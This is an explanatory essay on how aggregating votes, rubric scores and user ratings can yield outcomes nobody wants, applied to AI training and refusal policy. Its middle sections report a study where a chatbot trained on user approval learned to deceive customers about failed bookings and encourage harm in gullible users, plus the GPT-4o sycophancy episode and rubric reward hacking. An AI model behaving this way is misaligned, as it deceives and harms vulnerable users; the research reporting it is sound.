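The margin in favour of the third proposal is $n_0+n_2+n_3-n_1$, since people who vote YYN oppose it. The other two margins have the same form. All three are positive, and YYY wins, exactly when

$$n_0+n_1+n_2+n_3>2\max\{n_1,n_2,n_3\}$$

In the example, this is 3 > 2. If nobody votes YYY, $n_0$ cannot be positive, so the mixed ballots must supply the whole margin. Then $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ must all be positive, and each must be smaller than the other two combined, so the paradox requires support spread fairly evenly over several near misses.

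With four proposals, the winning combination can be the opposite of the most common ballot. Suppose three of eleven voters vote no on all four (NNNN), and the other eight split evenly between the four ballots with a single no. Every proposal passes by six votes to five, although NNNN is the most common ballot.

Brams and colleagues examined images of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when California voted on 28 statewide propositions. Eleven of the propositions won a majority in the county, but no voter had chosen the winning side on all 28. They say this is not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, and more than 99% of these must have received no votes. For the same reason, an AI system that settled 28 features of a response by separate majority votes would almost always produce a combination that no voter had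 chosen, however good the response was.

Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are more informative, since they allow only eight combinations of votes. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination, yes-no-yes, which ranked fifth in popularity. About a quarter of voters wanted all three bonds and another quarter wanted none.

### Premises and conclusions

Sometimes the questions are logically connected. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

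| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the employees vote on the conclusion, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If they vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results, they give it up against the wishes of all three. If they vote on all four questions, they accept every premise and reject what follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, in which a group may have to choose between following its members' votes on every question and holding a consistent set of views. Similarly, a moderation system that asked annotators three separate questions about a post and removed the post when a majority said yes to each could remove a post that every annotator would have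 kept.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem concerns any procedure that turns the judgments of two or more people into a collective set of judgments, and it has these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works whatever views people hold, provided that each person's views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which person holds which view.
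- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** for every proposition, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, but never both, and it accepts whatever follows logically from what it has accepted.

No procedure can meet all these conditions if the propositions include some $P$ and $Q$, their conjunction "$P$ and $Q$", and its negation, "not both". Suppose, for example, that one of three people accepts both $P$ and $Q$, another only $P$, and the third only $Q$. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter. $P$, $Q$ and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group must accept all of them or none. Accepting all of them is contradictory. If the group accepts none, it has rejected "not both",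 so it must accept "$P$ and $Q$". But that implies $P$, which the group has also rejected.

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions, but some ways of doing so can still produce results that no member endorses. Letting one person decide violates anonymity, but that person holds the resulting views. Majority voting also works if people can be lined up from left to right so that, on each proposition, all the supporters are on one side of all the opponents. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle. Voting only on the premises violates systematicity and keeps the group consistent, but as the pay example shows, it can commit the group to something that all its members oppose.

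### Averaging conflicting demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy the actions of a human or a planning program. Suppose half the demonstrations turn 30° left to avoid an obstacle straight ahead and half turn 30° right. If training minimises the average squared error, a heading of $\theta$ degrees scores

$$\tfrac12(\theta-30)^2+\tfrac12(\theta+30)^2=\theta^2+900$$

The best score is at $\theta=0$, which sends the robot into the obstacle.

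Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, trained simulated robots on about 10,000 routes from a planner that could see the whole map. A network that predicted one action at a time by regression collided in 56% of tests with familiar numbers of obstacles and 80% of tests on new maps with unfamiliar numbers. Their own method lists the passages between nearby obstacles, chooses one and steers for it. It collided in about 3% of tests in both settings. Listing the passages was not enough by itself. A network that received the same list but did not have to choose a passage reached its goal even less often than the regression network.

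Averaging may not explain all the collisions. Two methods that can represent several different actions, and so need not average them, still collided in 55% to 81% of tests. Peng and colleagues suspect that these methods kept switching between routes, but they note that they have not proven their explanations for each collision.

The problem also depends on how much the demonstrations conflict. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that can reach the same point with its joints in quite different positions. The average of two such positions may not reach the point. But Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues found little conflict of this kind in standard robot simulation benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive.

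### Adding up scores for separate traits

Some developers use rubrics to train language models on tasks without a checkable answer. A language model judge scores each response against a list of criteria, and a formula combines the scores into a reward. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the default is to add or average the scores.

Voting on proposals one at a time amounts to the same kind of sum. Suppose a combination gains one point for each proposal on which it matches a ballot and loses one for each on which it differs. Brams and colleagues show that the combination with the most points across all ballots always wins the separate votes. In the three-voter example, YYY gets one point from each ballot, for a total of 3, while YYN gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

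Such a sum cannot reflect how traits combine. Suppose one user wants a short answer with an example, another wants a short answer with caveats, and a third wants a long answer with both. Two of the three want each trait (brevity, an example, caveats), so the highest-scoring answer squeezes an example and caveats into a few lines, which all three users might find unreadable.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that adding up scores harmed a model's medical advice. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on summed criteria raised its score on a medical rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One was that the answer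 should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to name a specific item without analysing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

They then grouped the criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it and did nothing that defeated their purpose, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, which was still well below the untrained model's. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is stricter and gives no reward to a response that fails any essential criterion.

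Reweighting the criteria is a milder remedy. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that, with equal weights, several minor criteria can together outweigh factual correctness. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither new weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved rubric scoring, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. That test was of evaluating responses, and how scores are combined may matter more in training, where a model can learn to exploit whatever the combined score doesn't capture.

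In the medical experiment, two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the long ones in about 66% and 94% of comparisons. This suggests that training made the answers worse, but the experiment did not test whether any patient or doctor would have chosen them.

### When nobody's first choice is acceptable

It is tempting to infer that if nobody chose an output, nobody could accept it. But a good compromise is often nobody's first choice. In another example from Brams and colleagues, three people rank four options:

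| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | B | A | C | D |
| Person 2 | C | A | B | D |
| Person 3 | D | A | B | C |

Option A is nobody's favourite, but it beats each of the others by two votes to one. It also wins under the Borda count, which tends to favour compromises.

The three-voter example works the same way if the voters care equally about every proposal. Each voter disagrees with YYY on one proposal, whereas at least one voter disagrees with every other combination on two or more. YYY is therefore the only combination that is not rejectable, even though nobody voted for it.

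The inference can be correct if people care most about the votes they lose. *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral* (Benoît and Kornhauser, 2009) describes an election for sheriff, judge and fire chief with this pattern of votes. Suppose each voter values their preferred candidate at 5 points for the office they care about most and at 1 point for each of the others. If each voter loses the office they care about most and wins the other two, the elected officials are worth 2 points to each voter. The three defeated candidates would have been worth 5, so every voter would have preferred them.

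Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, proved that when nobody voted for the winning combination, the ballots alone can never rule out that every voter prefers some other combination. Each voter disagrees with the winner on at least one proposal and might care about that proposal more than all the others together, in which case everyone would prefer the exact opposite of the winner. If somebody did vote for the winner, that person prefers it to everything else, so there is no alternative that everyone prefers.

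When nobody chose the result of a vote, the ballots alone can't show whether it is a good compromise or something everyone regrets, so there is reason to find out how strongly people feel. Requiring that somebody chose the result would not solve the problem. Benoît and Kornhauser proved that if voters fill three or more offices separately, only a dictatorship can guarantee that no alternative is better for everyone. A dictator's choice always has one supporter, but it may be terrible for everyone else.

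Everyone can also regret the result when preferences depend on combinations, as with the three users who wanted different kinds of answer. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, found that separate majority votes can then select the outcome that everyone likes least. They also found that voting on the issues one after another prevents this. But Xia, Conitzer and Lang, in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, proved that everyone may still prefer almost every other outcome to the winner, even if voters know each other's preferences and plan ahead.

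For averages, the question is whether the midpoint is worse than both ends. Let $u_i$ be the value of an option to person $i$. Nobody has reason to accept the midpoint of two available options $a$ and $b$ if

$$u_i\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)<\min\{u_i(a),\,u_i(b)\}\quad\text{for every } i$$

The obstacle example meets this condition, because someone who would have steered left would still rather steer right than crash. Tossing a coin between left and right would be better for everyone than crashing, whichever way it landed. The committee's Wednesday meeting does not meet the condition, because everyone prefers Wednesday to the day the other half wanted.

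Developers need judgments of whole outputs to find out which ones people could accept. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many combinations as they like, which would reveal a compromise that everyone accepts and nobody ranks first. This is practical for eight combinations but not for 268 million. The comparisons used in RLHF work better here than scores for separate traits, because an annotator who sees two complete responses can reject one whose parts do not work together.

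## Maximising expected reward over many users

An annotator can reject a whole response, but the final step of RLHF adds up scores over all the prompts used in training. Write $D(x)$ for the frequency of prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$, and $r(x,y)$ for its reward. Apart from the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x D(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

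Suppose each person sends one prompt, and a change to the policy raises the reward by $g$ for each of $N$ people and lowers it by $L$ for each of $K$ others. The change raises $J$ exactly when $Ng>KL$, so a billion gains of 0.01 points each outweigh nine losses of a million points each.

Rating scales make severe losses even easier to outweigh, because they have a lowest score. On a scale from 1 to 10, the worst response can lower a user's rating by at most 9 points, so 91 people who each gain a tenth of a point outweigh it. This is true whether the response annoyed the user or persuaded them to gamble away their savings.

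The sum also protects individuals because each prompt has its own term, so a model that could choose each response separately would never have to make one worse to improve another. Conflicts between people arise when one change, such as a new default tone, affects the responses to many prompts, or when people with different needs send the same prompt. But if the reward is wrong for one kind of user, a model that can recognise those users can exploit the error with them alone.

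### Rare failures among a billion users

According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026), Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026. At that scale, a failure that harms one user in a million each week harms 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year if different people are harmed each week.

Trials on a sample of users can easily miss such failures. If a developer tries a new model on 100,000 people for a week, there is a 90% chance that a one-in-a-million failure will not occur. If it occurs once and lowers one person's rating by 9 points, the average falls by 0.00009. If ratings typically vary by 2 points from person to person, chance alone moves the average of 100,000 ratings by about 0.006, roughly 70 times as much. The average rating will not reveal the failure, so a developer would have to look for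 it directly.

### Learning whom to harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its users' approval instead of paid annotators' comparisons. They used simulated users, and the training worked as follows:

1. One language model wrote opening messages from users, in some settings with a description of the user's life and character. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replied.
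2. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings as thumbs-up examples and the sixteenth with the lowest as thumbs-down examples. They trained the chatbot to respond more like the former and less like the latter.
4. They repeated these steps with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

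Users are "gameable" if harmful responses can win their approval. When all users were gameable, the chatbot became harmful within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged people who talked about their addictions or violent urges. Because customers couldn't see the error message, it told them that failed bookings had succeeded. It also agreed with users' political views, even extreme ones.

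Few real people would thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users gameable. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the gameable users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two versions of one user whose descriptions differed only in character traits. The chatbot did not need to be told explicitly that a user was gullible, and the effect showed little sign of fading when even fewer users were gameable.

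How examples are selected may help explain how 2% of users could matter so much. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples are each a sixteenth (6.25%) of the conversations, so if gameable users give the most extreme ratings, their conversations can make up as much as 32% of either set.

The researchers tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the several versions they tried worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot instead learned the harder-to-detect tactic of talking customers out of booking, for instance by raising doubts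 about the weather at their destination.

Standard tests also missed the problem. A test on typical users will find almost nothing wrong with a chatbot that treats 98% of people well. On benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Adding safety training improved the scores of harmful chatbots without making them much less harmful in therapy conversations.

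The experiment used simulated users and models that are small by today's standards. The researchers found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they concede that some of their settings were unrealistic. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often commercial training does so.

By the proxy test, the problem is the measurement. Suppose a gullible user rates encouragement to gamble at 9 and honest advice at 4, but the encouragement leaves them 20 points worse off and the advice 5 points better off. A chatbot rewarded for true welfare would give the honest advice. It would have no reason to sacrifice this user, because nobody else gains from the encouragement, and it can already tell gullible users from others. Averaging contributes to the problem only by hiding the harm from the developer.

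### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after this study appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had become too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

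In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

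OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small shift in weight can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 3 points above the candid one. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. If the weight rises to 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

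Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no problems, but none of those that could affect a launch measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

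OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some users could opt in to try models early.
- Training would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.
- Users would have more control over the chatbot's personality, since one default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

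OpenAI's explanation is mainly about measurement. Thumbs-up ratings record whether people like a reply at the time, not whether it does them good, so a perfect measure of welfare might well have stopped the update. That depends on the figures, however. If flattery made 99.9% of users 0.1 points better off, because they enjoyed it and came to no harm, and made the other 0.1% 50 points worse off, average welfare would rise:

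$$0.999\times0.1-0.001\times50\approx+0.05$$

A company that launched whatever raised average welfare would then have released the update and harmed 500,000 of its 500 million users. OpenAI published no estimate of either effect, so we cannot tell whether better measurement would have been enough. A rule that lets a serious behavioural problem block a launch is useful either way.

The promised personality settings would let users who want candour avoid a tone that others prefer, so there would be less need to balance one group's preferences against another's. The settings wouldn't help people who would choose flattery that harms them.

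### How many users are in crisis

A small share of ChatGPT's users may be especially vulnerable to bad responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the percentage of users who show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The third column shows how many people that would be among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users in November 2026.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 1.2 billion | Share of messages |
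|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

These numbers are rough. The groups overlap, and the percentages are a year older than the user count. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results considerably. (For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, while the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.)

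The table counts people in difficulty, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Courts will have to decide some claims that it did. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that a court had combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more.

The last column matters for training because expected reward is averaged over prompts rather than people. If training prompts resembled ordinary use, one in 10,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Making the responses to those prompts 100 points worse would lower the average reward by only 0.01, and a gain of 0.02 on every other prompt would more than offset that.

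Average usage can also hide a vulnerable minority. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said fewer than 2% of teenagers chat with ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Two percent of a million teenage users would be 20,000 people.

Developers can avoid this dilution by testing difficult conversations separately. OpenAI did this for an October 2025 update to GPT-5, using more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health. Automated graders judged that 92% of the new version's responses met the company's standards, up from 27%. Even specialists sometimes disagree about the right response, and clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

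Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, published a larger evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 users in crisis, many of them deliberately difficult cases. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, so they may have behaved differently for consumers. The improvement is still large, but it would barely have changed an average over all of a chatbot's conversations.

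### One response for everyone who sends the same message

A model cannot treat two people differently if it sees the same text from both, and it usually cannot check who they are. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message in that context and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt other people. Claude can fulfil other requests even if most senders mean ill, because little harm could result or the benefits are large.

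Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the people who send a message would misuse the answer and cause harm $H$ each, while everyone else would benefit by $b$. Answering is better on average than refusing when

$$(1-\epsilon)\,b>\epsilon H$$

The table applies this rule to three requests, with invented numbers.

| Request | Benefit to each honest sender | Share who would misuse it | Harm from each misuse | Average effect of answering | Best policy |
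|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | +0.5 | Answer |
| How to make a virus more contagious | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | −90 | Refuse |
| An excuse for missing a party | 5 | 6 in 10 | 1 | +1.4 | Answer |

The second policy refuses 999,999 honest people to stop one attacker. A vaccine researcher with good reasons for asking loses 10 points, and the refusal is unjustified to her because nothing about her own case supports it. It is still not rejectable, because someone the attacker would have killed has a much stronger objection to an answer than she has to a refusal.

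If a million people ask Claude about cleaning products and it answers them all, it helps 100 who will misuse the answer. Each victim of that misuse has a complaint thousands of times larger than that of an honest user who would have to look the information up elsewhere if Claude refused. Judged by its outcomes, the policy of answering can therefore reasonably be rejected, even though it is better on average. Its defenders can reply that nobody knew in advance who would be attacked and that the policy improved everyone's prospects.

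Instead of answering fully or refusing, Claude could list the products to keep apart without explaining how to produce a dangerous gas from them. If this still gives honest users 0.9 points each and sharply cuts the harm from each misuse, to 100 points, the average effect rises from 0.5 to about 0.89.

Human professionals also answer strangers whose intentions they don't know, but different professionals make different choices. If one pharmacist wrongly turns a customer away, another may help. Anthropic points out that all copies of a Claude model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. If one copy wrongly refuses someone, the next will probably refuse them too.

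More context can distinguish people who would otherwise look alike. Suppose that, among the million people who ask about cleaning products, 90 of the 100 who would misuse the answer showed warning signs in earlier messages, but so did 1% of the honest ones. A chatbot that refuses everyone with warning signs and answers the rest fully raises the average effect from 0.5 to 0.94. But it also refuses 9,999 honest people, about 111 for each of the 90 it refuses who would misuse the answer. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its work on mental health, where it must accept false alarms to detect a useful share of the rare dangerous conversations.

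OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses the notes in later conversations if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with the notes and without them. This result is reassuring about typical users but provides little evidence about the few whom the system wrongly treats as dangerous.

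Background information about users can also make them easier to exploit. Williams and colleagues found that their chatbot used descriptions of its users to identify the gullible ones. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping its safety notes for a limited time and not using them for general personalisation. It still matters what the model is rewarded for when it recognises a vulnerable user.

Measuring welfare perfectly would not protect the vaccine researcher or the victims of the cleaning-product attacks. The harms and benefits in the table are already true welfare, and the policies that maximise the average still harm these people. To avoid these harms, Claude would need to know who was asking and why, which it cannot learn from any measurement of welfare. Without that knowledge, any response to these messages will leave someone with an objection, and the average weights that objection by how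 often it arises.

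## When a person may reject what is best overall

Moral philosophers disagree about whether an objection should count for more when more people share it. Utilitarians think it should, because they judge a policy by its total benefit. Their critics think someone who would lose a great deal can reject a policy even if it is better overall. Most of the arguments predate today's AI systems and concern rescues, vaccines and football matches, but they apply to any policy that affects many people.

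### Harsanyi's arguments

In the 1950s, Harsanyi published three arguments for adding up people's utilities. One is the aggregation theorem, which makes overall value a weighted sum of those utilities. According to Mongin and Pivato's *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018), he sketched the impartial observer argument in a few lines in 1953, then reviewed it and added the aggregation theorem in a longer paper in 1955.

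Harsanyi thought that moral judgments should be those of an impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being any member of society. An observer who maximises expected utility ranks policies by "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society", as Harsanyi puts it in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. In the example of 100 chatbot users, the observer would therefore accept a 1% chance of losing 50 for a 99% chance of gaining 1.

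The aggregation theorem needs no imaginary observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people who receive fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Write $U(\text{apple},\text{strawberry})$ for the overall value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and set $U(\text{coconut},\text{coconut})=0$. In a slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

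1. Compare two ways of using a coin toss. In the "together" gamble, heads gives both people the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the "apart" gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.
2. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like in either gamble, so the gambles are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. The ex ante Pareto principle holds that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. The gambles are therefore equally good overall.
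3. If overall value follows expected utility, then
$$\tfrac12\,U(\text{apple},\text{strawberry})+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12\,U(\text{apple},\text{coconut})+\tfrac12\,U(\text{coconut},\text{strawberry})$$
4. Doubling both sides shows that the value of pleasing both people is the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.
5. When only Ann's fruit changes, the same Pareto principle makes overall value follow Ann's own utility, multiplied by a fixed weight. The same is true of Bob, so overall value is a weighted sum of the two utilities.

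A developer can also defend a maximising policy without any theorem, by claiming that everyone gains from it in expectation. If each of the 100 users is equally likely to be the one who loses 50, the popular response gives each of them an expected gain of 0.49. But whether every user gains in expectation depends on how the risk is distributed among them. Low-income students who need information about the Pell Grant are certain to lose from a chatbot that leaves it out.

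### Objections to the premises

The theorem depends critically on the claim that the two gambles are equally good. In the "apart" gamble, either Ann or Bob gets the worst fruit and the other gets a good one. In the "together" gamble, they either both do well or both do badly. Someone who cares about inequality could prefer "together", even though neither Ann nor Bob has a selfish reason to. The ex ante Pareto principle excludes this concern because, under it, only each person's separate prospects matter.

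A choice can worsen everyone's prospects and still turn out better for some people, as a prudent refusal to gamble often does. The principle can sound hard to deny when such a choice is described simply as bad for everyone. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* is a forum post about CEV, a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if it were better informed. It warns that an AI that does not add up utilities can make "a choice that is bad for every member of the population".

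Another premise is that overall value follows expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond among those who deny this. Suppose two equally sick patients need a medicine and there is only one dose. If giving it to either patient is equally good, expected utility implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them. Yet tossing a coin seems fairer. Defenders of expected utility can save the premise by counting fairness as part of the outcome, so that a patient going without after an equal chance is a better outcome than a patient going without and never having had a chance.

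Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether even individual preferences fit expected utility. They argue that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all, and that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. If they are right, some people have no single utility number to add to the total.

Even if everyone has such a number, it may not measure what utilitarians care about. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. For example, if a person would just accept a 1 in 51 chance of a loss in return for a 50 in 51 chance of gaining 1, the loss counts as 50. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves describes Amartya Sen and John Weymark's objection that nothing shows these numbers are amounts of well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision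 theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise in this way. This is a reasonable defence of Harsanyi, but whether we add up his utilities or some other measure of well-being, enough small gains can outweigh one user's large loss.

An impartial observer might not choose the policy that is best overall. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people who did not know their position in society would choose the policy under which the worst-off person does best. In the chatbot example, they would pick the neutral response, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −50. Greaves calls this rule highly non-standard as decision theory, and it has the odd result that a penny for the worst-off person would outweigh any gain to everyone else. One can also reject the impartial observer argument altogether, because an observer who accepts a 1% chance of losing 50 is gambling with their own welfare, whereas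 the actual user who loses 50 never shares in the other 99 people's gains.

Rejecting one premise does not refute Harsanyi's whole case. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the 1955 paper also contains a third argument, which does not use probabilities. Harsanyi maintained that critics would have to defeat all three.

### Comparing complaints one person at a time

Steuwer traces the idea of the separateness of persons to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, among other works. Rawls objected that utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of reasoning that suits a single person. A person can sensibly spend an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person endures the hour and is spared the toothache. When one person has to suffer so that others can benefit, no one both bears the loss and gets the larger benefit. Nozick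 added that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek considers a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, which gives all six people an equal chance. On average, three people die if the coin decides, whereas only one dies if the five get the drug. If none of the six knew whether they were the one or among the five, each would have a 50% chance of survival with the coin and an 83% chance if the five always got the drug. Henning (2023) notes that some critics of aggregation still deny that we must save the greater number.

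Scanlon's test compares complaints one person at a time but avoids Taurek's conclusion by letting numbers break ties. If one life is at stake on each side and a second person joins one side, that person could reasonably reject a principle that ignored their presence, because it would give their life no weight.

Scanlon's best-known example concerns unequal complaints. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of the television station where he works, and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of people watching a World Cup match. Suppose Jones loses 1,000 points from the shocks and each viewer would lose 0.01 from the interruption. With ten million viewers, the total loss from rescuing Jones is 100,000 points, so a system built to maximise total points would leave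 him there. Scanlon's test compares Jones's complaint of 1,000 with each viewer's complaint of 0.01, so Jones should be rescued however large the audience is.

If missing a quarter of an hour counts as a loss of 0.01 points for each viewer, leaving Jones in pain gives the better total once there are more than 100,000 viewers. A utilitarian might answer that 0.01 is far too much, but a smaller number only raises the size of the audience needed.

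*Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, a forum post, turns Rawls's objection against opponents of aggregation. It argues that caring about people separately means wanting each person's well-being for its own sake, and that these opponents fail to do this. On this view, ten million viewers supply ten million separate reasons, and we can add them without treating the viewers as one person. Scanlon's supporters can accept that each viewer supplies a reason but deny that these reasons can combine to defeat Jones's, since no viewer could tell Jones that fifteen minutes of football mattered more.

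### Refusals that leave everyone worse off

Comparing people one by one also has unwelcome results. If we can save either one person from death or a million from becoming quadriplegic, the person facing death has the largest single complaint. A strict version of Scanlon's test therefore requires us to save that person and let the million become quadriplegic.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are already committed to letting headaches outweigh a death. The argument has two premises:

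- It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. (The risk would kill five people on average.)
- It is better for five million people each to run that risk than for five million people each to have a moderate headache for a day.

If both are true, and "better" is transitive, it is better for one person to die than for five million people to have headaches. The argument's weak point is that the person who bears the harm changes. People who drive to a pharmacy to cure their own headaches accept a tiny risk, and each may gain by it, but the person who dies in the conclusion has no headache to cure.

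Derek Parfit removes this difference by repeating the choice until everyone has had a turn. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a blog post, quotes the claim he uses as an example, that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute. Suppose there are a million and one people, and we face this choice once for each of them. If we always choose the year, everyone gains one year. If we always choose the minutes, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. So if we refuse to aggregate, each person gains almost a year less of life.

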